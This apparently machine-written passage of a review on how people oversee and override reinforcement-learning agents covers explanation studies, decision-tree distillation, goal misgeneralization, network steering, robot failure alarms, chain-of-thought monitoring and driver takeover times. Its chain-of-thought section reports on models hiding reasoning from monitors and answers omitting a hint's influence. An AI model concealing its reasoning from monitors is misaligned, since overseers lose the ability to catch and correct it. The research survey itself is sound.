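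| Zhang and colleagues | Other explanations, and the same people without any | Yes |
| Gajcin and Dusparic | A shorter explanation | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Video and snapshots only | Yes |
| Amitai and colleagues | Fixed clips | Yes |
| Menkes and colleagues | A lower-scoring summary | No |
| Solomon and colleagues | Other demonstrations, or a text notice | Yes |

The largest clear gains came from studies in which the explanation was available during the test. This seems to help a great deal, although it wasn't enough in the case of saliency maps in Ms. Pacman. An overseer at highway speed has to work from memory. Of the three studies that tested people from memory, one found no consistent benefit for prediction, one found that a fuller explanation was no better than a shorter one, and the study of policy summaries found an improvement. The evidence for briefing overseers in advance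 therefore comes largely from one experiment with an artificial fault.

### Explanations while the agent is running

The obvious next experiment would have people supervise a moving agent, with and without explanations, and count how often they take over too late or needlessly. A short search of 2026 papers on explaining RL agents found no such study. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded live interventions, but they studied when people step in, not the effect of explanations.

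Other studies from 2026 tested only prediction or teaching. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people used a decision tree to work out which action it would choose in scenes from Ms. Pacman. The researchers timed the answers, a step towards measuring speed, but a readable tree is much easier to predict than a neural network. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people predicted what would happen a few steps ahead, which is closer to what an overseer needs than predicting the next action alone. In the experiment on corrections in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot told people which feature of a task it was uncertain about before they demonstrated the task. The researchers compared this with a replay of the robot's behaviour and with no feedback.

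*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) is the closest study to live use. In it, 38 people worked with an RL agent on a fast-paced task. The 14 who got no explanations scored 125.00 on average, and the 24 who got them, as text or speech, scored 114.17. The difference could be chance (p = 0.136), but it doesn't support the idea that explanations help people who are busy. People who heard the explanations improved 2.4 times as fast as those who got none, but their peak scores were no higher. Speech may work better than text because people can listen without taking their eyes off the task.

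## Experiments that read or edit the policy itself

Engineers can also make the policy itself less opaque, which explanations from the outside do not do. They can build a readable policy, examine and edit the inside of a trained network, or train an agent to write out its reasoning before it acts. Most of this work happens before anyone has to override the agent, so, like testing, it helps the overseer mainly by giving advance warning.

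### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "is the gap to the car ahead below 20 metres?" Each answer leads to another test or to an action. Good trees are hard to train by trial and error, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama first trained a network and then trained a tree to copy it (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018).

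The VIPER method fits a decision tree to records of the network performing the task. It then proceeds like DAgger, with the network as the expert. The tree performs the task, the software looks up what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and it fits a new tree to the enlarged records. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

A small tree cannot copy everything. VIPER therefore picks its training examples in proportion to how much a wrong action could cost:

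$$w(s)=V^{*}(s)-\min_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

The first term is the value of the state if the network acts, and the second is the value of the worst action. HIGHLIGHTS uses almost the same score to choose clips. Here it concentrates the tree's tests on states where a bad action would lose the most value. In Pong, a tree trained this way needed 769 nodes (tests and actions together) to get a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for one trained with DAgger, which lacks this weighting.

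| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| A simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The robot's tree lost only 4% of the score, but it contains almost 4,900 tests. A person can follow a single branch to see why the tree chose one action, but they would have to read the whole tree to find out where it might fail. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly notes that a computer can always list the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, but people can't do the computations of a deep tree themselves.

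A program can check a decision tree without anyone reading it. Bastani and colleagues used one to test whether the 31-node tree could ever lose at toy Pong. The program found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers examined this case, found a group of states in which the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added one test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in those states. The program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took about five seconds.

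An engineer could repair the car with one bad lane the same way, by adding a test for the left lane. But the proof needed an exact model of how the ball moves, and nobody has an exact model of how other drivers behave. The researchers lacked such a model even for Atari Pong, so they couldn't attempt the proof there.

The flaw in the toy game came from the copying, since the original network didn't fail in that case. A tree is therefore a reliable guide to an agent's behaviour only if it controls the agent. If the network keeps control, the tree, like other explanations of the network, may be wrong.

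### What readability costs

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) copied trained networks into about 40,000 small policies, including trees, simple formulas and tiny networks. They estimated how readable these were by rewriting them as plain step-by-step programs and measuring how long each took to compute an action and how much space it took up, rather than by asking people. Trees scored as more readable than networks on computing time, but a compact network could score better than a large tree on size.

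The small policies almost always matched the original networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers in this version, and the running robot, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. More readable policies did not always perform worse, since in Pong the least readable policies were the ones that failed.

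These inputs were already structured lists of numbers. According to *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025), earlier tree methods needed either such inputs or features that people had designed by hand. With raw pixels, a person could read a test like "is pixel 4,031 brighter than 0.6?" but would learn nothing from it.

Engineers can also shrink a tree after extracting it. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a method that removes branches in stages, so a person can compare successive trees and see whether a cut changed the decisions or the score.

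### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions using only named concepts. The agent first turns the screen into a list of objects and their properties. It then computes relations between them, such as the vertical distance from the ball to the player's paddle. A small network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these numbers, and the VIPER algorithm then trains a decision tree to imitate it.

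The researchers traced a decision through the Pong tree and found that it depended on the distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. The computer opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, so the agent could do well by copying the opponent.

An ordinary deep network had the same fault. The researchers tested both agents in a version of Pong where the opponent is invisible but still plays, and both did about as badly as an agent that moves at random. Saliency maps of the deep network had not revealed the fault, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible.

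To correct the concept-based agent, the researchers removed the opponent from its list of objects. The agent trained on the shorter list scored 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible. (Bastani's Pong tree could not have had this fault, because its inputs described only the ball and the player's own paddle.) The researchers could not have corrected the deep network this way, because its input was the whole screen.

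Named concepts also make it easier to write new rewards, though not necessarily the right ones. In a skiing game, the researchers rewarded the agent for being close to the next two flags, which it was supposed to pass between. It learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, its final score was close to the human score.

Delfosse and colleagues report that their agents matched or beat deep networks on all nine Atari games they tried, but the guided version did worse in at least one, scoring 69 at Boxing against the network's 90. In Seaquest, the guided version scored 2,411, which is far below the human score of 20,182 but above the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving the game. Well-chosen concepts may therefore make readable policies possible for harder tasks, although the two studies' set-ups differ.

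Preparing the concepts may take the most work. The object list came from the game's memory and was almost free of errors, but a list built from a car's camera would not be that accurate. Someone also has to think of the right concepts beforehand. The researchers note that their list has nothing to represent a maze, which an agent needs in Ms. Pacman.

An auditor without access to the network can build a readable approximation of the policy by watching the agent. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes one way to do this. A person chooses simple descriptions of the possible situations, and software counts which actions the agent takes in each and what happens next. The person then proposes goals the agent might have, and the software measures how well the behaviour fits them. A simpler description is easier to understand but tends to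 be less reliable. The counts also can't cover situations that didn't occur while the auditor was watching, such as a car driving in a lane it never entered during that time.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

The Pong agent failed visibly once the opponent disappeared, but an agent can also remain skilled in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied such agents. One learned to get past enemies and obstacles in the video game CoinRun, where its only reward came from reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it and went competently to the end.

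"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, so an overseer could not have told from the agent's record which one it had learned. The overseer would not have seen any clumsy or hesitant behaviour either. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests and trained where keys were scarce. When there were more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them before opening the remaining chests.

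Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. This fix depends on someone thinking to vary the coin's position, which is easier once the fault is known.

Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun agents that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different wrong goals. This is a problem for any explanation based on value estimates, including reward bars and HIGHLIGHTS, because the estimates may reflect a different goal from the one the agent's actions pursue.

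### Redirecting a mouse through a maze

In a third game, a mouse had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to find out how the network controlling the mouse represented the cheese and whether they could change where the mouse went.

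The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes. Three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the two routes divide, predicted the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time.

Next they looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. They examined the channels with the cheese in different places and found eleven whose high values moved with the cheese.

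They tested this by replacing the values in those channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

Finally, the researchers set a single number in one channel to 5.5, at the position of a square they had chosen. The mouse often headed for that square and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to the square and calculated the geometric mean:

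$$\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In 13 by 13 mazes, the mouse's average probability of making a correct move toward the target square was 0.647 when one channel was edited and 0.695 when all eleven were. At 0.647 per move, the chance of ten correct moves in a row is about 1%. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, and squares near its usual route were easier targets, but these edits are still much less dependable than a brake pedal. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to its position.

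For a second kind of edit, the researchers recorded the layer's activity with the cheese present and with it absent, and subtracted one from the other. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar "top-right corner" difference attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the mouse away. An engineer who finds an edit that strengthens a behaviour therefore can't assume that reversing it will suppress that behaviour.

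Six researchers studied a network of 3.5 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and still could explain only part of how it finds cheese. An overseer could in principle use such an edit to control the agent during a run, and making the edit takes no time, but someone has to do the analysis first.

### Reading a plan before the agent acts

An overseer would often rather know what an agent is about to do than what it wants. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found information about what the agent was about to do inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Some mistakes are permanent because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. The agent had no built-in planning procedure.

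The researchers guessed that, for every square of the board, the agent might keep track of the direction from which it would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. To test this, they trained probes, very simple models that predict these directions from the 32 numbers the network holds for each square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before moving.

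They then changed the plans. The probe for each direction comes with a list of weights, *w*, and adding these to the network's numbers *g* for a square pushes the plan towards that direction:

$$g'_{x,y}=g_{x,y}+w$$

They designed levels with a short and a long solution and tried to make the agent take the long one. They counted a success only if it solved the whole level that way. This is how often it did, in 200 levels of each kind:

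| Layer edited | Agent takes a longer walk | Same, random edit | Box takes a longer route | Same, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These edits worked much more reliably than the ones in the maze, partly because the researchers repeated them as the agent moved and had built the levels for the experiment. However, the researchers had to guess the right concepts in advance. The concepts they chose suit a board of 64 squares, but it is hard to say what the equivalents would be for traffic.

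Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out more of the mechanism in a network of this kind, though not all of it. The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

An overseer who can read an agent's plan could see a mistake coming several moves ahead. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared agents designed to plan with agents that were not, and found that an agent's explicit plans predicted its actions much better than its neuron activity did. However, Bush and colleagues show the Sokoban agent planning an obvious route, then replacing it when it turns out to be blocked. An overseer who stepped in at the first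 bad plan would interrupt an agent that was about to correct itself.

### Alarms from inside a robot

The networks that control general-purpose robots are much larger. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements. Such models usually learn mainly by copying demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but people can't read them either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) identifies directions in two of these models that correspond to ideas such as speed. Strengthening those directions changed the robot's behaviour, both in simulation and on a real arm. *RoboIRS* (2026) also steers robots by adding to a network's activity while it runs, without retraining.

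Later work suggests caution about what such findings mean. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), researchers switched off internal features one at a time. In one model, three features accounted for nearly all the lost performance, but elsewhere the damage was too general to tie a feature to a particular event. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover information about the scene more than 99% of the time. It attributes failures to the later part of the network that produces the action, so a robot can correctly register where a bowl is and still miss it.

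The most useful result for an overseer is an alarm that works during a run, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues built in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (November 2026). They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the robot network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large collection. They gave a feature a name, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper about to close", only if the name was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active and held up in new runs.

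The alarm tracks how long each named feature has been active and how often it switches on and off. It takes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned from successful and failed runs, and goes off when the sum stays too high for several frames. Because the total is a sum, the system can show which features raised it. For example, if "gripper about to close" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot is closing its hand too early.

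In simulation with one model, the alarm that used the named features caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful runs. A similar alarm that used the raw activity caught 95% of failures and went off in 6% of successful runs. The alarm that used the named features also went off earlier, typically 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

Results on a real robot were weaker. When the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version caught 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm. The alarm typically went off two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. In the invented timeline, the uninformed passenger braked half a second too late, so braking two seconds earlier would have prevented the crash. But in a cup-stacking task, the alarm missed every failure at the first cup, because those runs stopped before reaching any state it had learned to recognise.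 The main version's results on the robot were not clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the recordings containing so little of each failure, and say that more attempts would not help. The operator stopped a failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% for one of the simulated models.

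The alarm was better at detecting trouble than at identifying it. A language model used the active features to write a short diagnosis, and it identified the type of failure correctly in 15 of 48 cases for one simulated model and 3 of 8 on the real robot. The overseer would know to check the robot, but not whether to stop the arm or guide it.

The feature names were not safe to use as controls either, because an operator who relied on them could send the arm the wrong way. In one model, strengthening a movement feature nearly always moved the arm in the direction of its name. In another, strengthening the feature for movement along one axis cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the name still identifies the right quantity, but the model encodes it with the opposite sign.

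### Agents that write out their reasoning

Some agents are language models trained with RL to reason in writing before they act. An overseer can read this reasoning, often called a chain of thought, without special tools, and it could settle questions that the actions leave open. In the earlier example of the agent that installs software, the log looked the same whether the agent had stopped early or hidden a failure, and the chain of thought might show which it had done.

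According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that whenever a model takes a harmful action it could not manage without reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning appears in the text in a form the reader can understand. The method fails if the model writes illegibly or in code, or reasons without writing it down. Even legible text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, which needs a separate test. The condition also leaves out harmful actions that take no reasoning, which probably include speeding up in the left lane.

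In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only a model's actions caught much less than those that saw only its reasoning or everything. The models in this study pass their input through the same layers repeatedly. With more passes, one small model's final answers sometimes became shorter and no longer mentioned that a hint in the prompt had influenced them, even though the prompt asked for a brief explanation, but its reasoning still included this information. In these examples the "action" was a written answer, so the difference may be larger or smaller for an agent that moves a robot or changes files.

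*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) distinguishes the information in a system's written reasoning from what a reader gets out of it. It measures the benefit of reading the reasoning by comparing an ideal reader of it, who knows the system perfectly, with an ideal reader who sees only the prompt. Real monitors know the system only approximately, so they may miss evidence in the reasoning. Training pressure can also make the reasoning itself less informative.

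An agent's written reasoning can help a person override it if the agent can wait while the person reads. At four words a second, a person needs 50 seconds to read 200 words. An agent that is about to delete a database can pause that long, and investigators reading after an accident can take all day. For a faster agent, a second model would have to read the reasoning and alert the person, who would then depend on that model to detect the problem, much as the Atari researchers depended on their blocker.

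## Simulator studies of how fast and how well people take over

Even if an overseer could read an agent's policy and knew exactly when it would fail, they would still have to look up, take in the situation and reach the controls. Driving researchers have measured how long this takes. In most of their experiments, a simulated car signals the driver to take over, so the driver doesn't have to judge whether the automation is failing. The results give a rough idea of how hard it would still be to take over from an agent with a readable policy. Experiments in which the car fails without a signal show what happens when people have to notice the failure themselves.

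### How long a takeover takes

Takeover time runs from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate control input. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles on the subject, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note that researchers usually record this input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. Putting hands back on the wheel doesn't count, because it may be little more than a reflex.

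Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. These yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of all 520 was 2.72 seconds. At 30 metres per second, the speed of the car in the earlier example, the distances are considerable:

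| | Takeover time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest average | 0.69 s | 21 m |
| Mean of the 520 averages | 2.72 s | 82 m |
| Longest average | 19.79 s | 594 m |

Braking to a stop at 5 metres per second squared takes another 90 metres, so if a stalled lorry blocks the road, a driver with the mean takeover time must receive the request at least 172 metres before reaching it.

Slower drivers need more. Takeover times are skewed, which means that most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In 14 experiments that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. Suppose that individual times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. The ratio then gives the width of that curve, σ:

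$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}}=e^{\sigma^{2}/2}=1.123,\qquad \sigma\approx0.48$$

If the mean response time is 2.72 seconds, half of all drivers would respond within 2.4 seconds. But one in twenty would need more than 5.3 seconds, and one in a hundred would need more than 7.4 seconds, in which time the car would travel more than 223 metres.

This calculation is rough, and the slowest drivers are probably slower than it suggests, because the reported averages leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide what time budget is safe. Crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and averages contain little information about those.

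### What slows drivers down

Some of the experiments compared two conditions directly. These are the average differences in takeover time:

| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| A device in the driver's hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
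| The second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A request with sound, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and sound come from five or fewer studies each. The researchers found no consistent effect of age.

Several of these delays would remain even if people could read the policy. Someone holding a phone would still have to put it down, and a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 40 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds. Drivers also respond more slowly in dense traffic because they have to check what is around them before they act. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic.

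Longer time budgets lead to slower takeovers for a different reason. Drivers tend to use the extra time, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The longest average in the collection, 19.79 seconds, came from an experiment in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry. That average is therefore poor evidence of how long people take when they need to act quickly.

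Practice also lowers the average takeover times. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people went through more than one condition, and drivers are about a second faster the second time. A driver whose car requests a takeover once a year will probably respond more like a first-time participant.

Times from real roads are shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in data from four vehicle manufacturers. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 34 metres in that time. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. These drivers were probably trained testers already watching the road, in which case their times don't apply to a passenger watching a film. Real danger may also make drivers take over faster, since a driver in a simulator knows a crash won't hurt.

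### How much time to give

A time budget has to be longer than the takeover time, because the danger continues after the driver first touches the brake. In the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed, researchers recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and when the reviewers subtracted the takeover times from the budgets, an average of 6 seconds remained. The two averages add up to 8.65 seconds, in which a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 260 metres. Many experiments use a budget of 7 seconds, but some researchers who tested it considered it too short for distracted drivers.

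Drivers use the extra seconds of a longer time budget to understand the traffic and to steer or brake smoothly. In one experiment, raising the budget from 3 to 15 seconds increased the average takeover time only from 2.07 to 3.08 seconds, so drivers still had most of the added time after they took control. With short budgets, drivers sometimes respond fast but brake or steer too hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

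Liang and colleagues propose that too long a time budget can also do harm. In their account, outcomes improve as the budget grows up to a point, after which safety levels off while comfort and efficiency slowly decline. Drivers may also mistake a request that comes long before any visible problem for a false alarm, and ignoring it puts them in danger.

They drew this curve from the literature without fitting it to data, and they call for experiments to test it. The evidence that short budgets are harmful is much stronger. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Having to ask earlier probably has a further drawback for a learning agent, which must predict its own failures further ahead and will more often ask when it doesn't need to.

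### When no request comes

Most of the times above start when the car asks the driver to take over. An agent can do this only if it detects that it is failing, or about to. The car with one bad lane has no such signal, so it would drive into that lane without a request. The time the driver needs to notice the problem then has to be added:

$$t_{\text{override}}=t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{takeover}}$$

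In the invented timeline, the uninformed passenger needed 3.5 seconds to notice that something was wrong. Adding the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds brings the total to 6.2 of the 7 seconds available. A driver one second slower than average would hit the van.

In 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected, the car made no request, and the time was measured from the event itself. The direct comparisons suggest that a missing request delays takeover by only about 0.6 seconds. But the events used for timing are usually easy to see, such as a car braking ahead, so they alert the driver much as a request would. A policy that has started to make a bad decision may give no visible sign for several seconds.

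Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied faults that are harder to see. Their participants supervised a simulated car on a bend. At some point the car began to steer slightly wrong, without any alert, and drifted towards the edge of the road. The researchers varied how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted, and measured how much of that time was left when the participant took over:

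$$\text{time left}=\text{time to the road's edge at the failure}-\text{reaction time}$$

People reacted more slowly and less predictably to milder faults. This is reasonable up to a point, since a mild fault leaves more time, but it means that how someone reacts to an obvious failure is a poor guide to how they will react to a subtle one. The researchers built a statistical model from the results that included the differences between people, and it predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

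Mole and colleagues report that drivers in earlier laboratory studies responded to obvious steering failures within 1 to 2 seconds. Drivers on real roads are unlikely to do as well. The participants in Mole's own experiment knew that their job was to keep the car on the road, and the car made an error, sometimes a negligible one, in every 15-second trial.

Mole and colleagues also describe a model of how drivers respond when automatic braking fails. As a car gets closer to the one ahead, the image of the car ahead grows in the driver's eye, and the driver brakes once enough of this evidence has built up. In one version of the model, the driver ignores any growth they expect, so someone who expects their own car to brake late starts counting the evidence late.

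### Losing track while watching

Supervising a car is also different from driving it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people an automated adviser for a navigation task and then made the adviser fail. People who had left the decisions to the adviser understood the situation less well and were slower to decide without it, a problem researchers call being out of the loop.

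Distraction makes the problem worse. Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019), in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns after silent automation*, studied simulated drives in which the automation failed without warning. As the title indicates, doing a non-driving-related task (NDRT), such as reading, affected both how drivers responded and where they looked. Mole and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with a second task reacted more slowly and left their lane more often.

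Drivers may regain awareness of the road well after they regain control of the car. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed*, cite on-road research in which drivers took at least 15 seconds to return to looking at the road as much as they do in normal driving. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 450 metres in 15 seconds, and the driver is already in control for most of that distance.

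Their own study suggests that people can stay alert if they treat watching as a job. Eight professional driving assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a hidden driver. The assessors kept checking mirrors and neighbouring lanes, and took control 43 times without being asked. But they were experts, the average session lasted just over an hour, and the researchers had asked them to think aloud. Someone who supervises alone every day lacks these aids to attention.

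### Showing drivers the car's plan

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, is the closest test of a transparent policy. It tested whether drivers catch unannounced failures more often when they can see what the car has detected and where it is about to go. Each of 48 drivers faced six failures in a simulated town. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle and the car didn't react.

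The researchers divided the drivers into four groups of 12. One group saw only the road. Another saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, so an object without a box was one the car had missed. A third saw the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, which ran straight through the hazard during a failure. The fourth saw both the boxes and the path.

The driver never took over in 32 of the 218 recorded cases, or about 15%. All the drivers had practised on one failure beforehand, and the hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least 8 seconds. When drivers did take over, they often did so late, with an average of 1.1 seconds left. The researchers counted a takeover in time as a success and skipped the rest of the scene, so they didn't test whether the driver would have avoided the collision.

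The displays had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation. The boxes raised awareness the most, and more aware drivers took over more often. However, drivers rated their own awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, which may have affected their ratings.

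Showing drivers the car's planned path had an estimated indirect benefit of 0.33 on the scale of the statistical model and an estimated direct effect of −0.34, so the two nearly cancel out. The direct effect could easily be due to chance with such small groups. Drivers who saw the path, alone or with the boxes, trusted the car more than drivers who saw only the road, even though the path showed the car's mistakes. Showing people what a policy is about to do can apparently reassure them without making them better at stopping it.

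### Thirty-eight physicians and an invented adviser

In medicine an overseer often has minutes instead of seconds, so studies there can show how well people judge an agent when they aren't short of time. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 38 intensive-care physicians treated simulated patients with sepsis, a severe infection that damages the organs. A mannequin served as the patient in a simulated ward with a working monitor and a paper chart, and an experimenter played the nurse.

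Each physician saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. They examined the patient and prescribed fluids and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed an AI system's recommendation. The physicians could change their prescription and ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, they said whether they would override the AI, meaning stop its recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

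The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, without using an AI system. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust. The researchers told the physicians that the supposed AI system had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients.

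Four explanations of the kind developers use for RL systems appeared next to each recommendation. One described in words how much more the system valued its chosen dose than the alternatives. The others gave the predicted change in the risk of death, the five most important pieces of patient data, and the three past cases that had influenced the system most.

| | Safe recommendations (152) | Unsafe recommendations (76) |
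|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop it | 29% | 83% |
| Physician would stop it or ask for a senior opinion | not reported | 92% |
| Physician asked for a second opinion | 36% | 57% |

The 92% figure depends on the senior colleague rejecting the dose, which is likely but was not tested. Even so, physicians with no time pressure would have let about one in six dangerous doses through on their own judgement. Festor and colleagues say they may have overestimated how often physicians stop unsafe advice, because the unsafe doses in the study were so extreme.

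The 29% is harder to interpret because physicians with the same information prescribed very different doses, and sepsis has no agreed correct dose. Someone who stopped a safe recommendation may have had a good reason. Still, the figure would matter a great deal in a hospital. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and physicians behaved the same way, about 97% of the recommendations they stopped would be safe.

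Colleagues also had some influence. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse, following a script, tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the dose to accepting it. Junior physicians stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses themselves, but they made up for this by asking for a second opinion more often than senior physicians did (in 70% of cases against 28%).

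### Where the physicians looked

Explanations might help an overseer reject bad advice by exposing the faulty reasoning behind it. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in the same experiment, using glasses that tracked the physicians' gaze (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*). They got usable data from 19 of the 38 physicians.

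Physicians looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians didn't look at the patient's chart or monitor significantly more either. They seem to have recognised most bad doses from their own knowledge, without investigating why the system had recommended them.

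The time physicians spent looking at an explanation also did not match how useful they later said it was. On average, they rated the explanations in general 3.2 out of 4. The user studies with game and highway agents found a similar gap between how much people liked an explanation and how much it helped them.

Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 physicians were too few to detect a modest difference. A more serious limitation is that the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the dose was safe or unsafe, so even a physician who studied them closely could not have found the error there. The experiment shows that physicians caught most unsafe doses without much help from the explanations, but not whether explanations that revealed the faulty reasoning would have let them catch the rest.

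### Overruling a policy that knows better

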